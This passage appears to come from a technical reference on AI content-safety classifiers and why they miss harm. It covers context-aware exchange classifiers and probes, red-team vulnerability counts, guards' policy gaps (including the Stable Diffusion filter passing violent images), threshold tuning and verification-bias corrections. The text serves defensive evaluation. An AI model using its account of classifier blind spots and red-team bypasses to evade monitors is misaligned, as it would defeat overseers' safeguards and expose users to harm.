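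A classifier that scores a reply while the chatbot is still writing it also lacks context, because the rest of the reply does not exist yet. A harmful and a harmless exchange may begin with the same words. Ordinary training, which labels every token according to the whole exchange, would push the score for this shared opening towards the middle, even if the opening is harmless. The developers therefore trained the probe with more weight on the tokens where its score was highest. The probe can then score an opening as harmless and raise the score later without much penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token would not stop a harmless reply.

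In the production-grade system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger exchange classifier. The final score for these exchanges is

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

where each z is a score in log-odds. On stored attacks, averaging a probe with a text classifier worked better than averaging two text classifiers, and the probe's scores were also less correlated with those of the text classifier. The developers chose the weights for that test on the same attacks they used to measure success, which favours the combination, but equal weights did nearly as well.

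### How much of the improvement came from context

The best evidence on context is the comparison between the first two systems. The developers set both thresholds for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, and the exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per query. But the counts are small. The exchange classifier had two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and the other system's rate would have produced about four. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about one time in four. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because this calculation treats queries as independent and red-teamers build on their earlier attempts.

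The exchange classifier was also based on a larger model, Claude Haiku 3.5, whereas the old system had used a small internal model to classify replies. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers detect more attacks, so the larger model may account for some of the improvement. The protected chatbot also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. To isolate the effect of context, the developers would have to test the same model with and without the request.

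A lower threshold alone is an unlikely explanation, because it should have increased refusals in production, which instead fell from 0.073% to 0.038%. The scores must have become better at separating harmful from harmless exchanges, unless the traffic was very different in the two measurement periods.

The later systems add little evidence about context because they also read requests and replies together. The cascade had about the same vulnerability rate as the exchange classifier but reduced compute by a factor of 5.4. Most of that saving came from a newer second-stage classifier, which alone reduced compute by a factor of three. Adding the probe then reduced the system's compute by about another factor of eight. The production-grade system had one vulnerability, and the cascade would have had about 1.7 over the same number of queries. That difference is too small to show that the production-grade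 system is safer.

Together, the three systems that read the request and reply together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the system with separate classifiers. Chance would produce a difference this large in their favour only 4 to 5% of the time. This is better evidence that the new systems are harder to break, but it doesn't show that context is the reason, because for the last two systems the developers also changed the payments to red-teamers, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria. The table also omits some successful attacks. With considerable effort and automated tools, experts outside the programme found ways to get past the cascade on most questions.

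Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the original figure came from a different set of classifiers tested on different traffic. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the rebuilt first system had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade.

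Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the first system's misses a lower output threshold would have caught. The example of identical replies shows that some misses must result from the design of any classifier that reads only the reply, but their number cannot be determined from the red-team results.

### Evidence from other studies

In an earlier study, *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop a chatbot from helping anyone make a bomb. Here too, a classifier that read the whole transcript, request and reply together, did better than the other defences they tested, including input and output classifiers, though it still failed in some cases. The study is not independent evidence, because several of its researchers also worked on Anthropic's system.

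Two other studies examine the opposite case, a classifier that reads the request without the reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven chatbots answer the same 6,000 requests. Of the 41,944 replies the researchers kept, a language model judged 1,535 harmful. For 509 of the requests, at least one chatbot gave a harmful reply, but all seven did so for only 18.

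These counts show the limits of a classifier that reads only the request. It gives a request the same verdict whichever chatbot answers, just as a classifier that reads only the reply gives identical replies the same verdict. To catch all 1,535 harmful replies, it would have to flag all 509 requests, which would also flag about 2,000 harmless replies, or 5% of all the harmless ones. The limit is less strict for an operator with only one chatbot, because its classifier could learn which requests that chatbot answers harmfully.

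Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned five classifiers on requests and replies, then tested them with and without the replies. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.04 for random scores on this data and 1 for a perfect ranking. Four of the classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 with the request alone and between 0.65 and 0.71 with both. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, rose from 0.05 to 0.89. The comparison exaggerates the value of the reply, because none of the classifiers was trained on requests alone. With only the first 30% of the reply, the classifiers reached roughly 85 to 95% of their full performance, so a system that scores replies as they are written can often stop a harmful one early.

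In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a rule that sent a reply to review if its request had any severity rating above zero caught 77% of harmful replies. It missed all 32 harmful replies to requests rated zero. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would send every reply to review.

None of these three studies tests the same classifier both on the reply alone and on the reply with its request. The research on Wikipedia comments made the equivalent comparison, but those comments were neither written by a chatbot nor meant to evade a classifier.

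### When a classifier judges the request instead of the reply

Giving an output classifier the request can also make it worse at judging replies. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) trained a classifier on 478,532 replies together with their requests. Nearly 98% of the harmful replies in this data were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well in training by judging the request and largely ignoring the reply.

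They tested for this with 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed harmless.

| Replies flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful one | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
| Neither | 40.4% |
| Only the harmless one | 0% |

In 86% of the pairs, the guard gave both replies the same verdict. On the harmful replies it flagged, the first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. Where it flagged neither reply, a lower threshold would catch more of the harmful ones but probably flag many of their harmless counterparts too. The guard's input contained the information it needed, so these misses came from the scoring function.

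Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy of the guard on about 106,000 further replies, in which each harmless reply had a harmful counterpart to the same request. They averaged the copy's weights with the original's. On six public benchmarks, the miss rate fell from 30.2% to 19.5% and the false-positive rate from 23.0% to 14.3%. A threshold change could not have lowered both. Some of the gain may not carry over to new data, because the developers had used the original guard's errors on these benchmarks to decide what the new replies should cover.

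The matched pairs can mislead as well. In an early attempt, retraining raised the share of correctly judged pairs from 13.9% to 88% but barely improved the benchmark results. Different language models had written the harmful and harmless replies, and Lenin and colleagues think the guard had partly learned to recognise which model had written a reply. In the later data, the same model wrote both replies in each pair.

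### The cost of context and what remains out of view

Requests are often much longer than replies, especially when they include documents or earlier turns. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, Sharma and colleagues found an average of about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 tokens of reply. At those lengths, an operator who runs only an output classifier would have to process more than 30 times as much text to add the context. Anthropic's first system already ran a separate classifier on the input, so the exchange classifier's 50% extra cost came mainly from using a larger model to read the replies. Anthropic reports that its final system, which uses a probe, adds only about 1% to the cost of running the chatbot. However, the probe requires the chatbot's activations, which an operator who uses another company's chatbot usually can't access.

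A classifier can also miss a short harmful passage in a longer input, as in the tests by Kramár and colleagues. An operator who adds requests to the input also needs a new benign pool to set the threshold, made up of harmless requests paired with their replies and similar in length to real traffic.

Even a classifier that reads an entire conversation cannot detect harm that only becomes apparent across several conversations. Suppose 100 users have identical conversations about an ordinary technical question, and five of them are collecting the pieces of a harmful project over several conversations. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time must flag all 100 or none. Lenin and colleagues leave even scoring whole conversations to future work.

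To detect such a project, an operator has to keep conversations long enough to compare those from the same account. This fails if the user has spread them over several accounts or services. By the time a pattern is visible, the operator can close the account or withhold the next piece, but cannot take back the replies already sent.

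## Harm that falls outside a classifier's written policy

Even a classifier that reads the whole exchange scores it against a list of harms, so an exchange whose harm isn't on the list will probably get a low score.

### Low scores by design

Meta trained its first guard model to consider only the harm categories in its prompt. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt that lists these categories, each with a description of what is and is not allowed. In some training examples, the developers deleted every category that the text violated and changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". An erotic text, for instance, was unsafe if the list included sexual content and safe if it did not. In other examples, they deleted only categories that the text did not violate and kept the label.

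Suppose a fifth of what an operator considers harmful is missing from the list, and the guard scores this fifth exactly like harmless text. If the guard catches 90% of the listed harms at a 1% false-positive rate, its overall recall is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 72%. Even if a lower threshold caught every listed harm at a 10% false-positive rate, recall would be only 82%. This is the contaminated model from the medical literature, with the unlisted harms as the items that carry no signal.

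### Missed harms in the Safety-Flag benchmark

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compares four guards with six general language models on the same items. The benchmark combines about 1,400 items from seven public collections, about half of them harmful. The items include requests, statements about social groups and, in the BeaverTails collection, requests paired with replies, so the miss rates are not specific to output classifiers. Hu left the collection on everyday moral judgements out of the comparison with guards because guards are not designed to assess them.

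| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Six general models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general model. One general model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised that average by flagging about 82% of harmless items, but without it the average is still about 23%. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed more harmful items than the general models did, while WildGuard and Aegis missed fewer, though each of those two had an advantage on one of the six collections, which overlapped with its training data.

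Hu links the higher miss rates to harms outside the guards' documented coverage. The only specific evidence is that ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which distinguishes 14 types. The paper does not break down any guard's miss rate by collection or category, so the share of misses due to gaps in coverage is unknown.

BeaverTails can account for at most a third of ShieldGemma's misses. The six collections count equally, so even if ShieldGemma missed every harmful item in BeaverTails, it must have missed about 40% of those in the other five. Some of these may also fall outside its four categories. Something other than this short list of categories could also explain why ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, since OLMo-2-7B, a general model not trained on a guard's list of harms, missed 94% of them.

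Llama Guard 3 has a much longer list, with 13 categories that include hate, defamation, privacy and specialized advice (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Missing categories are therefore a less obvious explanation for its 34.5% miss rate, especially since Karne found that it recognised nearly all requests when they were worded bluntly but missed most of the same requests when they were worded indirectly.

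A guard could also give a hateful statement a lower score because it contains no slur or profanity. Hu gives the example of a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools, which OLMo-2-7B missed and two other general models flagged. Hu does not report how the guards judged this or similar statements, so we cannot tell from the paper how many of their misses are of this kind.

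If Llama Guard missed such a statement, the fault would lie in its scoring function rather than in its policy's coverage. Inan and colleagues' guidelines prohibit advocating discrimination based on disability, whether or not the text contains slurs, and Llama Guard 3 has a category for hate. Statements of this type usually contain enough information to recognise the harm. In the collection containing this example, OLMo-2-7B missed 72% of the harmful statements, while the larger Qwen2.5-32B missed only 5% and flagged 19% of the harmless ones.

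Hu did not vary the thresholds. Each guard's error rates come from its own "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts.

The two guards with the fewest false alarms missed the most harm, which higher thresholds alone could also explain. If each guard's scores for harmful and harmless items followed bell curves of equal width, lowering the thresholds until each guard flagged 13.1% of harmless items, as WildGuard does, would reduce Llama Guard 3's miss rate from 34.5% to 17% and ShieldGemma's from 50.2% to 26%. The reductions would be much smaller if many of the misses are harms that the guards' policies don't list and that score like harmless text. Hu has released every guard's confidence for each item, so other researchers could test this by varying the thresholds and sorting the remaining misses by category.

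### An image filter without a threshold for violence

The filter that first shipped with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, is a clearer example of missing coverage. It converted each generated image into a vector and measured the vector's similarity to 17 stored vectors, each of which represented a prohibited concept and had its own threshold. If sᵢ is the similarity to concept i and tᵢ is that concept's threshold, the filter blocked the image when

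max(s₁ − t₁, …, s₁₇ − t₁₇) > 0

The developers had published the vectors but not the concepts they represented. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the concepts and found that all 17 concerned nudity or sexual content. In their tests, the filter did not stop violent or gory images.

The filter had no threshold for violence that an operator could have lowered. Lowering its 17 thresholds for sexual content far enough would eventually have blocked violent images too, but it would have blocked ordinary images at about the same rate, unless violent images resemble sexual content more closely than ordinary images do. The filter automatically lowered these thresholds when an image resembled one of three further concepts, all depictions of children. Rando and colleagues found that it still let through violent images of children.

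Newer image guards are often vision-language models, which can read a list of harms along with the image. In principle, an operator can add violence to the list, but a guard trained on only one list may not follow a new one. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that the developers of LlavaGuard, one of these guards, trained and tested it on a single set of nine categories, although they advertise it as configurable.

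*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether image guards follow the policy they are given by showing them the same image under two policies that require opposite verdicts. A guard gets credit only if both verdicts are correct, so one that ignores the policy gets none. This is stricter than an ordinary benchmark, where a guard can do well by recognising images that most policies prohibit.

### Guards that read the policy at run time

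Several text guards take the policy as part of their input, so an operator can add a missing category by describing it. Inan and colleagues proposed this for the first Llama Guard, using either a description alone or a description plus two to four examples per category. But *LPG* (2026), which introduces a newer guard of this type, describes Llama Guard 3 as static and unable to adapt to custom policies.

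OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard for this use. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for new or changing harms, and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier.

Adding a new policy to the prompt of a guard trained on a fixed list may have almost no effect. In *AdaGuard* (2026), Feng, Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3Guard the applicable policy as text and compared it with guards trained to follow changing policies. They tested the guards on DynaBench, from *DynaGuard* (2025), which contains conversations with user-defined rules, and on their own set, AdaptiveSafety, which consists mainly of records of AI agents' actions, with policies of up to 100 rules. The false-positive rates in the table are this reference's own calculations from the published precision and recall.

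| Model | DynaBench: violations caught | DynaBench: compliant items flagged | AdaptiveSafety: violations caught | AdaptiveSafety: compliant items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 2% | 0% | 26% | 8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 69% | 9% | 73% | 45% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 75% | 21% | 82% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 9% | 94% | 42% |

Qwen3Guard caught six of the 267 violations in DynaBench. AdaGuard-8B, a Qwen3Guard model with further training, caught 200. Its training data included pairs with the same agent actions but different policies and opposite verdicts, so the guard could not learn to reach the verdict from the actions alone.

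The high false-positive rates limit how useful these guards are in practice. DynaGuard and AdaGuard each did better on the set their own developers had built, and flagged far more compliant items on the other. An operator with a new policy would probably see results closer to those on the other set. The false-positive rates would probably be lower on real traffic, because many of the compliant items in AdaptiveSafety differ from a violation in only one detail. Still, an operator who blocks flagged replies would have to measure the false-positive rate again after every change to the policy.

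### Policies with many rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply long policies to conversations between users and chatbots. It has three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The first policy averages 16 rules, each of which applies independently. The second adds exceptions and conditions that change how other rules apply. The third has a similar structure but uses invented concepts, so a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety. The table shows how often two models named exactly the rules that the conversation violated.

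| Model | Input | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Exact match is a strict standard, because a model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of them right in only 37% of conversations. An operator who wants to block a harmful reply needs to know only whether it breaks at least one rule, which the exact-match figures do not measure. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the labels. Language models produced the labels, and experts checked only a sample, agreeing with more than 90% of the labels in it.

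Still, the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is too large for the number of rules alone to explain. An accuracy of 94% per rule would give about 17% across the second policy's 29 rules. When the researchers presented one rule at a time, along with the parts of the policy relevant to it, gpt-oss-safeguard's score rose back to 42.3%. Its main difficulty with exceptions was therefore finding and combining the relevant rules in a long policy. It still did poorly on the invented concepts, even when given one rule at a time.

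Checking each rule separately in a policy with 29 rules requires 29 runs of the guard, and false alarms accumulate over the runs, as they do when a classifier scores a reply repeatedly. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 1%, each check could flag only about 0.035% of compliant replies if the errors are independent. A guard with extreme scores, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, may have no threshold that gives such a low rate.

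Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 sometimes wrongly flagged a chatbot for making a prohibited statement when the chatbot had only attributed the statement to someone else or rejected it. Adding a category to the policy can therefore cause new false positives on harmless discussion of that subject.

Training a classifier for the new category may still be better if there is enough data. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform the guard, and that the guard can be slow and need a lot of computing power. An operator could use the guard while collecting examples of a new harm, then train a faster classifier on them.

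### Misses or disagreements about policy

In some tests, a guard that passes an item outside its policy has clearly not missed anything, since it gave the verdict its policy requires. Zhang and colleagues point out that DynaBench includes rules such as never using emojis. If Qwen3Guard passes a reply with an emoji, that is no evidence that it is bad at detecting harm. Its 2% recall on DynaBench mainly shows that it does not follow custom rules.

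The objection that a miss is really a disagreement about policy is weaker when the operator's own policy prohibits the item. If an operator prohibits violent images but installs a filter that checks only for sexual content, the operator's system misses violent images even though the filter works as designed. The difference between the two policies causes the miss, but the operator still has to change the classifier's policy or add another classifier. If the operator's policy permits the item, nothing has gone wrong, even if a benchmark counts it as a miss.

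Benchmarks have to decide whether to count harms outside a guard's policy, and the choice affects which guard looks better. Hu excluded the moral judgements because they are outside what guards are built to detect, but counted harmful BeaverTails items against ShieldGemma even if they were outside its four categories. Both decisions are defensible. Excluding the moral judgements makes the comparison fairer to the guards, and counting the BeaverTails items shows an operator with a broad policy what ShieldGemma would let through. But a miss rate that mixes unlisted harms with listed ones does not measure how well a guard enforces its own policy.

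Even the labels can reflect a disagreement about policy. Hu had two language models relabel samples from six of the collections. Both models agreed closely with the original labels on five. On the Aegis collection, each disagreed with about four or five of the 25 labels, but the two agreed with each other on nearly all the items. Either random labelling errors or a difference between the Aegis policy and the one the models applied could explain this. Where the models disagreed with the labels, a guard's apparent misses may be correct under a reasonable alternative policy.

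Two policies can also list the same category but prohibit different content within it. Under the guidelines of Inan and colleagues, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply that does not provide links to health resources is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive. Another operator might allow the same reply. A lower threshold can sometimes make a guard stricter in the way an operator wants when policies differ in degree like this, provided that the guard's scores rise with severity. Ding and colleagues' tests of Qwen3Guard showed that training only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels does not ensure that they do.

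## Telling the two kinds of miss apart in a deployed system

A badly placed threshold, a poor scoring function, missing context and a gap in the policy all have the same visible result, a harmful output that scores below the threshold. To find out which of these caused the misses, an operator has to collect some and test them, and collecting them is often harder.

### Finding the misses

An operator who reviews only flagged outputs learns how many flags are correct but finds no misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example in which a language model labelled job adverts as remote or not. A researcher who read only the adverts labelled "remote" would find the label almost always right, but would not learn how many remote jobs the model had missed.

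Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients with a positive screening test, so few missed cases are found and the screening test's sensitivity looks higher than it is. Begg and Greenes published a widely used correction in 1983. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

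*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the correction with 500 imaginary patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Counting only the patients who had a biopsy gives a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%. The correction treats these patients as typical of everyone with the same scan result. That gives about 67 diseased patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans, so sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

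The same calculation works for a classifier. Suppose it flags 10,000 of a service's 1,000,000 replies, and reviewers find that 500 of the flagged replies are harmful. They also read a random sample of 10,000 from the 990,000 unflagged replies and find 5 harmful ones. Scaling the sample up to all the unflagged replies gives an estimated 5 × 99 = 495 misses, so recall is 500/995, or about 50%.

This estimate is rough because it depends on five replies. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 160 to 1,155 misses, which puts recall between 76% and 30%. Even if the reviewers had found no misses in the sample, recall could be as low as 58%. A sample of 100,000 with 50 misses would narrow the range for recall to 43–58%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published results. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases,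 but a single missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

In the example, only 0.05% of the unflagged replies are harmful, which sounds reassuring. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) shows how this share depends on recall:

harmful share of unflagged items = π(1 − r) / (1 − b)

where π is the prevalence of harm, r is recall and b is the share of all items that the classifier flags. When harm is rare, the result is tiny whatever the recall. A classifier that caught nothing would leave a harmful share of only 0.1% here.

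Reading so many harmless replies takes a lot of work, but a language model can do much of it. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) searched 5,018,079 police reports of Texas road crashes for mentions of a pregnant person involved in the crash. A keyword screen flagged 6,840 reports. A model read all of these and a random sample of 499,306 others, and people judged a sample of the reports it had read without seeing its answers. The final estimate was 5,467 crashes, of which the model had confirmed 5,333 among the flagged reports.

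An operator who copies this design needs people to check every miss the model reports. If the model wrongly calls 0.1% of harmless replies harmful, it will report about 10 false misses in the sample of 10,000, along with at most 5 real ones. People should also read some of the replies the model passes, since it may miss the same kinds of harm as the classifier. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, sensitivity looks too high when positive results get a better reference test than negative ones. The same would happen if people reviewed the replies the classifier flagged and a weaker model reviewed the rest.

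The sample can include a larger share of high-scoring replies than of low-scoring ones, as long as every reply has a known chance of selection above zero. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged replies and 5,000 of the other 980,000. Each miss found in the first group then counts as 2 misses in the estimate, and each miss found in the second counts as 196.

If some replies have no chance of being selected for review, no weighting can correct the estimate. In *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in a service that screens satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel below the ocean surface. Experts review images from a queue organised by the classifier's score, and a fixed rule determines which ones they see. Pinelo and colleagues conclude that adding randomness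 to the selection would let the service correct future estimates, but not estimates from reviews it has already completed.

A random sample gives a fair estimate of recall but usually too few misses to diagnose. For the tests below, an operator can add harmful outputs from incident reports and test sets. These outputs are not typical of the traffic, so they shouldn't count toward the recall estimate.

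### Checking the label and the decision

The easiest test is to check whether the output is a miss at all. The answer can depend heavily on the labels used, as Sandoval and Topcu (2026) show in *Regime-Conditional Verification* with guards that read requests and replies together. On one dataset, WildGuard's verdicts disagreed with a language model's labels on 6.8% of items but with human labels on only 1.3%, so at least four in five of the apparent errors were correct according to the human labels. WildGuard was trained on data from the same collection, which may inflate its agreement with the human labels. Still, an operator who relied on the language model's labels might have retrained a guard to change verdicts that human reviewers would consider correct.

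The operator should also score the missed item again. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) sent each of 2,332 messages three times to a commercial service that screens for fraud, bullying and similar harms. Although the version stayed the same, 3.2% of the messages received different decisions across the runs. A missed item that the classifier flags on the next run may lie close to the threshold.

Even a stable miss may come from the rule that turns a score into an action. The service returns a risk score and can also recommend an action, and Tuzhykov counted a message as flagged only if the service recommended an action. For English messages about gambling harm, the AUROC was 1.000, so every harmful message scored higher than every harmless one. Yet the service recommended no action for 14.4% of the harmful messages. A threshold on the risk score could have caught them all with no false positives.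 Real messages may be harder to separate, since language models wrote the whole test set. A company that the vendor had engaged funded the study.

### Ranking the misses and sweeping the threshold

The operator first finds where each confirmed miss ranks among the unflagged harmless outputs, because a slightly lower threshold catches only misses near the top. A miss's raw score alone doesn't give its rank. Of the 2,587 waves that the satellite classifier missed in live use, 2,580 scored between 0.01 and the threshold of 0.935. Pinelo and colleagues describe these images as ambiguous rather than confident rejections, but that range covers nearly the whole scale. A lower threshold helps only if few images without waves have similar scores.

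The operator then lowers the threshold in steps and compares the recovery at each step with what chance would produce. This comparison needs more than a handful of misses. For example, when the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 10%, chance would catch two or more of five misses about 7% of the time. A threshold that recovers 36% of misses would catch none of the five about one time in nine. With 50 misses, the expected catches are 4 or 5 by chance and 18 at a 36% recovery rate, so the two are much easier to tell apart.

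Another way to measure chance is to pair each harmful item with a harmless version of itself. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests a language model that judges an AI agent's work from its final reply. The researchers inserted four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It would have flagged the same runs just as often without the faults, so even the 76% rate is not evidence of detection.

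The operator should count the flagged items directly at each threshold. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, audited 21 published versions of a classifier that compares an AI agent's reply with the records the agent retrieved. The published code estimated error rates at a threshold of 0.5 by linear interpolation between the nearest thresholds with known rates. For one version this gave a false-positive rate of 50.0%, but only 23 of 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%, scored 0.5 or more. Counting directly changed the false-positive rate for 19 versions, and changed that rate, recall or both for all 21.

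The version with the largest error makes a single yes-or-no test, so it can produce only two scores. A threshold at the higher score gives a false-positive rate of 1.5%, and one at the lower score gives 100%. Interpolating between these points gives about 50% near the middle, although no item scores there. For a version that combines three measurements, the error was much smaller, 2.2% instead of 1.9%. Interpolation could cause similar errors with reasoning guards, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1.

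A lower threshold is worth using if recovery is well above chance at a false-positive rate the operator can accept. If recovery is near chance, the misses are structural for this score on this mix of traffic, but this result does not reveal the cause.

### Resetting the threshold for each type of traffic

Even when a threshold sweep over all traffic gives poor results, one group of outputs may only need its own threshold, so the operator should sort the misses by language, length, subject and source. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guards in eight domains, such as social media and human resources, and found that their strengths differed by domain but were fairly consistent within each one.

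Misses may depend more on who wrote the message than on its language. Tuzhykov tested English, Ukrainian and mixed-language messages, and recall was no lower for the other two than for English. But the service caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators and only 63.6% of reports from bystanders. It flagged none of the 126 harmless accounts of past incidents, so a lower threshold for reports may be possible. Confirming this would require the scores for both the bystander reports and the harmless accounts.

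For each group, the operator uses harmless items from that group to set a new threshold, then applies the two-threshold test to see whether the old threshold was the problem. The operator also needs to check the new threshold on fresh items, because it can fit the items used to set it too closely. Xiao set thresholds that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each of two language models. On replies to differently constructed requests, the same thresholds flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's.

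The satellite classifier shows how a drifted threshold differs from worse detection. About ten days after the developers had fixed their test data, the false-positive rate at the same threshold had risen from 0.34% to 1.0%, while the AUROC had barely changed, from 0.993 to 0.987. A new threshold would have corrected most of the rise in false positives. Detection then worsened in live use over the following weeks. Recall was 66.9%, compared with 82.7% in the final test before deployment, and the published counts imply a false-positive rate of about 4%.

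A shift of all scores in one direction would have raised both recall and the false-positive rate, or lowered both. Here recall fell and the false-positive rate rose, so the classifier had become worse at telling images with waves from images without them. The live AUROC of 0.933 supports this. The experts had mostly reviewed high-scoring images, which inflates the false-positive rate. That selection also tends to leave out missed waves, so the real drop in recall may have been larger.

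### Retraining with other seeds and designs

If new thresholds don't help, the score needs to change. Before retraining the whole classifier, an operator who can read its activations can train a small probe to predict when the classifier's verdict is wrong. Sandoval and Topcu did this for three guard classifiers and compared it with a version that used only the guard's score. The score-only version keeps the scores in the same order, so for items the guard had passed, it is equivalent to lowering the threshold. Each guard had passed some harmful request-reply pairs, and the table shows how many of them each version caught.

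| Dataset | Guard | Caught using the score | Caught using the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Beaver | 70% | 81% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 70% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuard | 6% | 38% |
| WildGuardMix | Beaver | 45% | 55% |
| WildGuardMix | Llama Guard 3 | 10% | 35% |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuard | 3% | 29% |

Beaver's score could recover most of the misses that its activations could. For the other two guards, the activations contained information about many misses that was missing from the score. The activation probes blocked between 2.6% and 8.8% of harmless pairs, so these results don't show what they would recover at a 1% false-positive rate.

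A probe may fail because the test has too few items. Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 changes in traffic and retrained the probe after each. In 13 cases, the probe didn't return to within five percentage points of its earlier performance, however many labels they used. They examined one of these cases more closely, and the probe passed when the test had 2,820 items instead of 300.

Developers can next compare classifiers trained separately, with different architectures, training methods or seeds, which set the random choices made during training. Pinelo and colleagues varied all three. At 80% recall, their chosen model missed 173 of 865 known waves. The five versions of that model trained with different seeds all missed the same 106 waves, and the classifiers from every model family, training recipe and seed all missed the same 34. The number missed by every classifier stayed at 34 as they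 moved the threshold to give recall between 70% and 85%.

If five seeds had each missed a random 20% of the waves, they would be expected to share fewer than one miss. Had the developers changed only the seed, they would have found a core of 106 waves that every model missed, three times as many as remained after they also tried other designs. Adding more models can shrink this core further but cannot enlarge it.

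The constant 34 is good evidence that small changes in the threshold would not help with these waves. It is only weak evidence about large changes, because at 80% recall the models flagged only about 0.35% of images without waves. An operator who could accept flagging 5% of those images might still recover part of the core. Pinelo and colleagues call the other misses "recoverable", but they mean that a later image of the same place or a newer model may catch them. They also expect the core to be larger in live use, because the known waves came from the queue organised by score.

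When several models miss the same case, the input may still contain the information needed to catch it. The satellite models learned from the same labelled collection, so they could all miss a kind of wave that is rare or mislabelled there. Karne's monitors all did poorly on indirect wording, but retraining two of the guards recovered most of their misses on similar requests. Models trained on separate data may not fail independently either. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out that safeguards with little training data in common may still depend on the same chatbot's behaviour, and treats shared failure as something to measure.

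A persistent core is therefore a good reason not to buy another classifier of the same kind, but it doesn't justify giving up on detection. Human reviewers can provide better evidence of whether the missed outputs are detectable. If they can reliably tell the missed outputs from similar harmless ones using only what the classifier receives, the input contains enough information and the training is probably at fault. If they can't, the classifier may need more context.

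### Adding context or matched training data

The cleanest way to test whether missing context caused the misses is to add that context and keep the model the same. When the judge in *trajectory-judge* also received the agent's steps, it flagged all 200 faults that had left the reply unchanged and none of 100 clean runs, so the misses had come from the missing input. Real faults may be harder to recognise than the inserted ones, so a deployed system would probably gain less from the added context.

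Sometimes the missing context is whether the reply is permitted. Xiao constructed 64 pairs of cases with identical visible text, in which a separate policy allowed the reply in one case and prohibited it in the other. As with the hundred identical replies, only a rule that used the missing information could get both cases right.

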